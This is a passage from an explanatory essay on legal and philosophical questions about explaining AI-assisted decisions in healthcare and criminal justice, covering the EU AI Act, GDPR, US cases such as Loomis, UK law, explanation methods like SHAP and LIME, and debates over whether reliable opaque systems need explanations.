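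The second problem is that Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. Taken literally, this also limits Article 86. Every Annex III system in use in December 2026 predates the December 2027 starting date, so its deployer could argue that it owes no explanation until the design changes significantly.

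The European Union requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2, 2030, but sets no such deadline for private systems. Later copies of an unchanged model can also keep the exemption, because it depends on when the first unit of that model went on the market. A private hospital could therefore buy a scan reader in 2030 that is exempt from the new requirements because another hospital bought the same model in 2027.

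People may also not know that they have anything to ask about. Article 26 contains the duty to tell them that a high-risk system helped to make a decision, but for Annex III systems that duty starts in December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. People will formally have the right to an explanation for at least 16 months before they are owed the notice that would prompt them to use it.

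### Police and criminal courts in Europe

The Law Enforcement Directive gives defendants weaker rights than the GDPR, so the CK judgment does not automatically help them. Article 11 of the directive prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, unless a law authorizes them and guarantees at least human intervention. The rights to an explanation and to challenge the decision appear only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. The directive's right of access also has no equivalent to the GDPR's right to information about the "logic involved," and governments can restrict access to protect an investigation.

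The CJEU found stronger protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned a law under which airlines send passenger records to the authorities, who search them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The court ruled that the authorities could not use self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. It reasoned that it might be impossible to understand why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could deprive that passenger of an effective remedy in court.

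This goes further than CK's case, where the company had to correct the lack of an explanation, because the court treated opacity in the passengers' case as a reason not to use that kind of system at all. The court also required officials to review each match individually, after noting that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly matched. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must normally be able to do so too, except where state security is at stake.

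The court was interpreting a law on air travel, so its ruling does not ban every opaque system that police use. But the right to an effective remedy applies across EU law, and a defendant could use the same argument against a risk score that nobody can explain.

### Disclosure in American courts

People in the United States have no general right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis argued that a sentence based partly on COMPAS violated his right to due process because he could not see how the tool weighed its inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that he had received his scores and could check his questionnaire answers and public records for mistakes.

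The court required warnings instead of disclosure. A presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must tell the judge, among other things, that:

- the company has used trade secrecy to avoid revealing how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk people, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
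- nobody had yet completed a study checking the tool against Wisconsin's own population.

Such warnings give the judge reasons to distrust COMPAS in general, but no way to tell which scores are wrong. They help the defendant even less. The court thought Loomis could check his answers. Rodríguez could check his too, but he still needed months of investigation to show that one of them mattered.

Idaho addressed this problem by statute in 2019. Builders of pretrial risk assessment tools must open the data and documents behind them to public inspection, auditing and testing. A defendant can review all the calculations and data behind his own score, and neither the builder nor the user can invoke trade secrecy to withhold them. He can then correct an entry and work out the new score, as the shoplifter's lawyer did. The law covers only pretrial tools, so a prisoner in Rodríguez's position would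 still need help from a parole board or a court.

### What developers owe American doctors

In health care, American disclosure rules mostly protect clinicians. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. It must also support a clinician rather than a patient and must not analyze medical images.

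This exemption gives developers an incentive to explain their software but does not force them to. A company with an opaque model can instead ask the FDA to authorize it as a device, but must then satisfy the agency about its safety and effectiveness. Image-reading software cannot get the exemption, no matter how well the company explains it. The test also concerns what the clinician is able to review, so software can qualify even if she never looks at the information.

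A 2024 federal rule required developers of certified electronic health record systems, from January 2025, to give their customers information about the predictive tools they supply, including the inputs, the intended use, the training data, and how the developer tested for accuracy and fairness. This information would help a hospital decide whether to use a sepsis model, but the rule gives patients no right to it. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements.

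### Keeping records

Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these records are meant to identify risks, help the provider monitor the system after sale and help the deployer monitor its use. Article 12 does not mention complaints or lawsuits by patients and defendants. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* states that deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, a minimum that is too short for many legal claims.

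The general rule also leaves open how much of the human response a log must record. In the invented sepsis case, a log could include the inputs, the scores and the alert but not the fact that a doctor looked at the alert for 8 seconds. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, calls this missing information the interaction-trace gap. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, so logging only inputs, outputs and errors will not satisfy Article 12. Courts have not yet ruled on this reading.

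The rules for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, are more specific. According to *Article 12 record keeping*, a log must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. Police must also document every use in the case file. Such a log in Detroit would have recorded who checked the match with Robert Williams, but not what they compared.

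The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive requires automated police systems to log who consulted or disclosed personal data, when, and why. These logs can reveal that an officer looked up a neighbor, but they don't preserve the version of the model that scored a suspect. California's law on AI-drafted police reports is unusual in requiring agencies to keep the text the AI generated.

### Overseeing the system

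The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. *Article 14* (AI Act Service Desk) requires the provider to supply a system that lets reviewers understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The deployer must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since the Pakistani physicians in one trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still followed many of the AI's errors. A 2025 paper, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it. A provider can add an on-screen warning, but only the hospital or police force can give reviewers enough time. The paper also points out that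 the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A regulator could more easily check whether training took place than whether reviewers correct errors.

The European Union's "AI literacy" rule is one of those in effect in December 2026, though the EU weakened it in July. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could comply by offering a course without testing whether its nurses can interpret a sepsis score.

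Two competent people must separately confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police from this requirement if they consider two checks disproportionate. Two people comparing the same lookalikes may also make the same mistake. A separate rule is more useful because it forbids the police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match from recorded footage. Even so, a witness's choice of the same face from a lineup might count as additional evidence, a loophole that Detroit's settlement closed.

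Police will also need authorization from a judge or another independent authority to search for a suspect in this way, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They will not need it for the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. This exception would probably have covered the search that led to Williams's arrest, because police were trying to identify a man in a security video.

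*Loomis* addresses oversight by limiting what a COMPAS score may influence. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain the other factors that support the sentence. They may still use it for questions such as whether someone could be supervised safely in the community. That question is hard to separate from whether to imprison the person, so compliance may depend more on how judges write their reasons than on what influenced them.

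California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can make that decision. The tool must take into account the patient's own history and circumstances, and it cannot base its conclusion solely on group data.

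Under this law, a refusal could therefore not be based only on a prediction drawn from millions of similar patients, such as nH Predict's. A physician who signs hundreds of refusals a day might still appear to comply, but the law lets state regulators inspect the tools, so they could check. The law would not have helped Gene Lokken, because he lived in Wisconsin and federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans like his.

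### The right to contest

Under the GDPR, a company that makes an automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent must let the affected person reach a human, give her side and contest the result. If a law authorizes the automated decision instead, that law must include suitable safeguards. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. BEUC, the European consumer organization, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must still enable people to challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc expects the article to have a limited effect, partly because it does not apply where the GDPR already provides the same right.

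European patients and defendants can have wrong data corrected even when a person made the decision. The CJEU treated this right as separate from the right to an explanation. The GDPR lets a patient see her data, probably including any score a hospital has calculated, and have mistakes corrected. The Law Enforcement Directive gives suspects similar rights, with more exceptions. Someone could therefore have a wrong entry in a risk score corrected without knowing anything about the model, but would need another law, such as one on appeals or bail, to reopen the decision.

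The United Kingdom changed its rules on February 5, 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. The old law generally prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions. The new one generally permits them, provided that the organization:

- informs people about the decision;
- lets them make representations;
- lets them obtain human intervention;
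- lets them contest the decision.

Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information. The police have similar rules, but they can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

These safeguards apply only when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". Suppose a British hospital uses a score to allocate scarce rehabilitation places. If the decision is fully automated, a patient who is refused a place can demand human intervention and contest the result. If a manager considers each recommendation and accepts nearly all of them, the hospital can argue that the patient has neither right under these rules, though she may still be able to complain to the hospital or seek judicial review.

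To get them, she would have to show that the manager's involvement was not meaningful. Under the Act, anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which helps her if it was based almost entirely on the score. Her best evidence would be review times and override rates, which the hospital holds. British courts do not have to follow *SCHUFA*, which was decided after the UK left the EU, so she cannot count on a judge treating the score itself as the decision.

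In the United States, the right to contest an AI-assisted decision usually comes from the law governing that type of decision, such as the law on insurance appeals, bail hearings or criminal appeals. A patient or defendant therefore doesn't need to prove that a computer decided alone, but nothing in an ordinary appeal obliges the institution to reveal that it used an algorithm.

### What explanation methods deliver

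Even where the law requires an explanation, current methods may not produce the right kind. Sovrano and colleagues translated the AI Act's duties into technical properties. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must cover an individual decision that has already been made, and it must be faithful to the model, stable and short. Technical documentation for regulators must instead describe the whole model in detail before anyone uses it, so a single explanation is unlikely to serve both purposes.

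They then combined their ratings of explanation methods into a score:

score = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

Each part has a maximum score of 1. For Article 86, faithfulness measures whether the explanation includes the inputs that mattered and omits the others. In the robustness score, stability has full weight and resistance to manipulation has half weight. The table applies the formula to four methods, including DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations.

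| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues stress that a high score does not prove compliance. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but a more serious problem is that averaging can hide a low score on a mandatory property. Anchors ranks second because its rules are very short, although it scores only 1 out of 5 for stability, which the researchers treat as mandatory under Article 86. If every mandatory property had to score at least 3 out of 5, only two of the ten methods they rated would pass: SHAP and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules.

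DiCE also gets 1 out of 5 for stability, so repeated runs may produce different counterfactuals. The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual might be enough for CK, but it did not specify which one the company should give her if there are several. The company could therefore choose the one that suits it best.

The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied," so a company that relies on a badly fitting surrogate, such as a poor LIME formula, has explained a procedure it did not use. SHAP uses the model's real outputs, but a patient cannot learn from the shares it assigns to each input what would have happened if a reading had been different.

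None of these methods fully meets the requirements of Article 86, because they explain a system's output rather than the decision based on it. A SHAP chart for the shoplifter would show how his pending charge affected his score, but not why the county put that score in its strictest category or whether the judge would have set the same conditions without the score. The deployer has to get that information from its policies, its decision log and the judge's written reasons.

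In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including SHAP charts and contrasting cases. They collected nine completed questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals. The participants found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR.

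The group of experts was small, and the study covered fully automated lending, not medicine or criminal justice. Its most useful finding is that the experts' judgments of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help someone exercise her rights. By that test, a hospital or court could meet its duty better by plainly listing the data it used, the threshold it applied and the name of the person who can change the decision than by providing a more accurate chart.

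## Whether a reliable system needs to be explained at all

Laws that require explanations are based on the view that people need to know how an AI system affected a decision about them. Several philosophers disagree, at least for systems that work well. Two invented cases can test their arguments. In a hospital, an opaque model indicates that a woman is developing sepsis, and her doctor recommends antibiotics. In a court, an opaque model rates a man as likely to miss his trial, and the judge detains him. In this scenario, tests have shown that both models predict better than doctors and judges. The dispute is over whether the hospital and the court still owe these two people an explanation.

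### Trust without understanding

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a system they don't understand if it is reliable and its decisions can be justified. Their example is paracetamol, which people have taken for decades although scientists still don't fully know how it relieves pain. People trust it because of clinical trials, regulators and their own doctors.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes a similar view held by the philosophers Durán and Jongsma. They say a doctor can rely on a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system without knowing how the system chose it. But they require more than a good test score for a system to be reliable. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well, because expert knowledge suggests that facial structure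 is not a reliable sign of criminality.

Babic and colleagues add that understanding a system does not guarantee trust. They imagine a simple and otherwise fair formula for allocating donated organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who read the formula would trust it less. A transparent rule can therefore be a bad one, but transparency is still useful because a reader would spot the penalty immediately. If a neural network applied the same penalty, an auditor would find it only by comparing patients according to the cars they drove, and few auditors would think to do that.

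### Good reasons and real reasons

Babic and colleagues want institutions to justify their decisions rather than explain them. A justification gives good reasons for a decision, whether or not those reasons produced it. In their example, John gives blood because he wants a free test for a contagious disease. His motive explains his action but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

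This is the point of their comparison with appeals courts. An appeals judge reviews only the stated reasons, even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favors the police. In a footnote, they allow an exception for evidence of a bribe. The exception matters because a model that relies on race is arguably more like a bribed judge than a slightly biased one, and someone who reviewed only the stated reasons would miss the reliance on race.

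Babic and colleagues would look for such problems in the pattern of decisions. They describe a kidney waiting list in which the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. It is hard to see what could justify this order, and people can object to it without knowing how the model works.

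A less extreme pattern can be harder to judge. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. That might be defensible if the white patients are sicker, but not if the hospital is failing to recognize illness in Black patients. To find out, the hospital would have to check how it measures sickness.

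In the sepsis case, the hospital could justify using the model by showing that the warnings save lives, that they work about equally well for different groups, and that their benefit outweighs the harm of unnecessary antibiotics. The woman's doctor would not need to know how the model weighed her lactate.

The detained man is harder to satisfy. The court might tell him that he has a pending charge and once missed a hearing, and that people with such records often fail to appear. That could be a good reason to detain him without being the reason for his high score. Hatherley and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money when he is really protecting his own job. Lack of money is a good reason, but he would still reject the proposal if the money appeared. Similarly, the detained man might get his charge dropped and find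 that his score hardly changes.

A detained defendant could test the court's reason against other cases. If the court cites his pending charge and missed hearing, but released 60 of 100 defendants with the same charge and a missed hearing, those two facts do not justify treating him differently from the 60. The court would have to say what sets him apart. If the only difference is the score, the court would have to find out what raised it.

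Huang and Grote use "justification" for the decision to use a model at all, which developers and institutions have to defend. A person who contests a decision is challenging only their own result, and they have to find the error themselves. A court could therefore be justified in using a model that is wrong about a particular defendant.

### Explanations that simplify

Babic and colleagues dismiss post-hoc explanations as rationalizations because they only approximate the model. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still be useful, just as scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. Doctors also rely every day on explanations from human experts, which often don't match how the experts reached their judgments.

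On this view, a doctor needs a functional understanding of the system, which includes being able to predict how its output would change if the inputs did. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. Buijsman cites the same study among experiments in which explanations did little to improve people's performance or their reliance on the AI, and he says they did not make people better at predicting its output. Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure, since someone can learn to predict a model's output without learning when to overrule it. Hatherley and colleagues also cite Senoner's trial, in which radiologists were more accurate with heatmaps than without them.

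An approximate explanation is safest when someone can check it quickly. If a chart suggests that a high lactate reading caused a sepsis warning, the doctor can repeat the test and see whether the score falls. A detained man cannot rerun the model used in his case, so if the explanation he gets is wrong about which entry mattered, he may spend his only hearing disputing one that did not affect the result.

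The comparison with human experts is also limited, because experts can be held to the reasons they give, even if those reasons leave out part of what moved them. When a judge says that a missed hearing decided the case, a lawyer can ask what she would have done without it, and can object if she ignores a missed hearing in the next case. SHAP shares for one defendant need not restrict the model's output for the next, as Günther and colleagues proved for trees of unlimited depth.

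Hatherley and colleagues would supplement post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations" of how the developers designed the system, tried to avoid bias and worked with its users. They would also add information about the system's reliability and the cases it handles badly. This would help a hospital choose a sepsis model. It could also help a doctor learn that the model performs poorly for a group that includes her patient, but she could not use it to determine whether a particular warning is right.

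### When accuracy does not improve decisions

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results have reason to want explanations. An accurate model improves decisions only if people use it well, and they often don't. He cites an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters used AI to assess 44 job candidates. Those whose AI was right 85 percent of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75 percent of the time, apparently because they put in less effort. In another study, business consultants used GPT-4 on problems it handled poorly. Their answers were 16 percent worse than those of consultants without AI, and 29 percent worse if they had first been briefly trained to use it.

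The evidence that explanations would fix this is weaker. In one experiment, people solving puzzles with a chatbot relied on it less if it explained its answers. Those who saw only answers kept relying on it when its accuracy dropped. Buijsman also cites studies in which explanations tailored to a task made the AI easier to check and reduced overreliance. But he concedes that standard methods, such as feature attributions and counterfactuals, have shown little or no benefit. He thinks they fail because they don't give people a real understanding of the system. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, because whenever an explanation fails, anyone could say it didn't give real understanding.

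Buijsman's second argument is that explanations help people deal with mistakes that surface later. The cause of a mistake is sometimes clear without an explanation. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the shape and color made the cause obvious. Subtler errors are harder to trace. A patient or defendant who accepts all the facts in a decision may also want to dispute the reasoning, which she can do only if someone tells her what it was. Buijsman admits that finding the cause of an error may not help developers fix it, because often they can correct a neural network only by retraining it.

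He also concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite all these problems, people who care only about results have no objection to it. A hospital could therefore rebut this part of his case with a good clinical trial showing that fewer patients die when doctors see the unexplained sepsis warnings. A court would find it harder to produce such evidence, because it never learns how many of the people it detained would have come back for trial.

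### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman's own solution is to give opaque AI jobs that leave the final decision explainable without it. He describes three designs:

- A sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them, and the doctor makes her diagnosis from the test results.
- In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI read each mammogram independently, and a woman has further tests if either of them flags hers.
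- A health insurer's AI approves claims that score above a threshold, and an employee who gets no help from the AI decides all the others.

In the last design, the AI can approve a claim but not refuse one, so anyone refused can ask a person for the reasons. A court could copy this by letting an opaque model approve releases but not detentions. The model might release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and a judge would hear the other 300 cases without seeing the scores. Any defendant the judge detained could then appeal against the judge's own reasons.

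One flaw in this design is that the judge would know that all 300 had failed the screening, which might make her stricter with them. Another is that it protects the defendant's right to reasons better than that of someone harmed by a wrongful release. An insurer that wrongly approves a claim loses some money, but if a court wrongly releases a man who then attacks his former partner, the partner has good reason to ask why the model approved his release.

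### A person's claim to know the rules

All the arguments so far would lose force if explanations made no difference to results. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives an argument that would keep its force even then. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge and the state executes him a year later. He did not know the rules, so he could not have avoided punishment by following them, and he could not defend himself either.

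Vredenburgh calls what he lacks "informed self-advocacy," the ability to influence the rules, plan one's life around them and hold officials to account for mistakes. She thinks people have a right to the explanations they need for this when an institution has power over them and they cannot realistically avoid it. Buijsman summarizes two related arguments. Lazar says that people with power over citizens are legitimate only if they explain how they use it, and Chan says that respect for patients requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation.

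Vredenburgh has fairly general explanations in mind. An institution should state its rules, the main reasons for them, and what people can usually do to get a better result. It does not normally have to reveal what motivated a particular official. Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, for example, spread people's yearly earnings evenly over the year, so it wrongly accused seasonal workers of earning too much in months when they had no work. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct their debts without a detailed explanation of their own notices.

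People may also need help to use an explanation. After Indiana automated its welfare decisions, applicants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate," but they no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing. Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates. She also warns that an explanation is useless without a way to appeal.

She accepts that the duty must not be too burdensome, and it becomes stricter as the stakes rise. An institution that imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to must not use an opaque procedure that keeps those people from learning how to comply. That would probably rule out the model in the detention case. The woman with sepsis has a weaker claim because she can refuse the antibiotics. Her claim would be stronger against an insurer that refused to pay for her care.

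Vredenburgh is less convincing when she suggests that an institution could decide with a complex algorithm and explain its decisions with simpler rules that approximate it. She also says that false explanations are useless or harmful, and the simpler rules can be false for the person who receives the explanation. Knowing the rules also does not always help people follow them. The Public Safety Assessment is completely transparent, but a 21-year-old cannot avoid the two points it gives him for his age.

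### Do critics hold machines to a higher standard?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of automated decisions. Depending on what is meant by an explanation, they say, it is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what matters. They also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy. According to Buijsman, the ethicist Alex John London similarly argues that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that a rule favoring explainable systems over more accurate ones could leave diseases undiagnosed.

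*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* argues that rigorous testing and review by public agencies can justify using at least lower-risk medical AI without explanations. Explanations are not essential for detecting bias either, since researchers have found racial bias in a health care algorithm that was not explainable.

One reply is to hold everyone to the same demanding standard. In *Explanation and Agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) argue that people have a general moral right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and that they don't understand, whether or not a computer was involved. Vredenburgh likewise says her argument applies to any opaque bureaucracy.

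The objection that a reliable system needs no explanation has more force in medicine than in court. Some of the endoscopists who rejected correct AI advice could say only that it "did not feel right," and hospitals let them practice. It would be odd to ban a more accurate system because it can't explain its advice any better. Courts already expect judges to give reasons for taking away someone's freedom, so requiring reasons when a judge relies on a score applies the existing standard. Judges and parole boards often fall short of that standard, which is a reason to improve their explanations.

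Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. Nobody knows how rare these cases are because, by definition, only an explanation would reveal them. Legal systems also protect people against rare errors when the harm is serious enough, for example by allowing appeals after a criminal conviction.

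### Treatment and detention

Medicine and criminal justice seem to differ because doctors can judge a treatment partly by patients' later health, while a court also has to justify detention to the person it locks up. Later health can show that a treatment works across a group, but often not which patients it helped. Suppose a trial finds that sepsis warnings reduce deaths from 80 to 60 per 1,000 patients. The hospital then has excellent evidence that the warnings work, but it cannot tell which 20 patients they saved, because a patient who recovers after antibiotics might have recovered anyway.

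A patient can still accept a trial's average result as a reason to take a drug, because she wants the outcome the trial measured and bears both the risk and the benefit. If she disagrees, she can refuse the drug.

Suppose a court that uses a risk score detains 100 more people out of every 1,000, and as a result 50 fewer miss their court dates. The other 50 would have turned up. The court may think this a reasonable trade-off, but the benefit goes to other people and the detainees have no choice. An average improvement does not explain why any particular one of the 100 should be detained for it. Each detainee needs reasons that apply to him and a chance to answer them.

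This difference also exists within health care and within criminal justice. An insurer that ends a patient's rehabilitation, or a hospital that places her low in the queue for a kidney, imposes a loss on her partly for the benefit of others. Her position is then similar to the detained man's, and Babic and colleagues also think that decisions about scarce resources call for a justification. Conversely, a court could use an opaque model to choose which defendants get text messages reminding them of their court dates, and a defendant who received one would have little reason to complain.

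### Can good oversight replace explanation?

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 30 AI experts whether they agreed that "effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." The Review's *AI Explainability* reports that 77 percent disagreed or strongly disagreed.

Many panelists said that oversight and explainability serve different purposes and support each other. Several feared that a reviewer who does not know why a system produced an output can only rubber-stamp it, a worry mentioned in the full title of the MIT Sloan Management Review article. Others pointed out that developers need explanations to fix faults and that affected people need them to challenge decisions.

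Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management dissented, calling AI explainability "a fallacy" because the systems have become too complex. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said that oversight does not remove the need for explainability, but that people must rely on strong oversight and expertise when an explanation isn't possible.

The result measures opinion among experts whom the organizers chose, and the panelists did not test the claim. The result is also hard to interpret because the statement assumes that oversight is already effective, whereas several panelists answered that it cannot be effective without explanations. Someone could agree that most real reviewers need explanations to oversee a system effectively and still accept the statement as written.

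The rubber-stamp argument is too strong, because a reviewer with independent evidence can catch an error without knowing how the model made it. A doctor can order a blood culture, and a detective can check a suspect's alibi. In the Swedish screening design, the radiologist doesn't need to know why the AI flagged a mammogram, because she reads it herself. Good oversight of this kind reduces the need to explain the model when the purpose is to catch errors in individual cases. As Green demands, an institution still has to show that its reviewers can catch errors this way, and a judge with five minutes for each hearing probably cannot.

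Oversight does not reduce what the institution owes the affected person. If a judge has weighed the evidence herself, she can explain the detention in her own words, and the defendant may not need an explanation of the model. If she has mostly followed the model's score, she has no independent reasons to give him, and the court must either explain the score or decide the case again without it.
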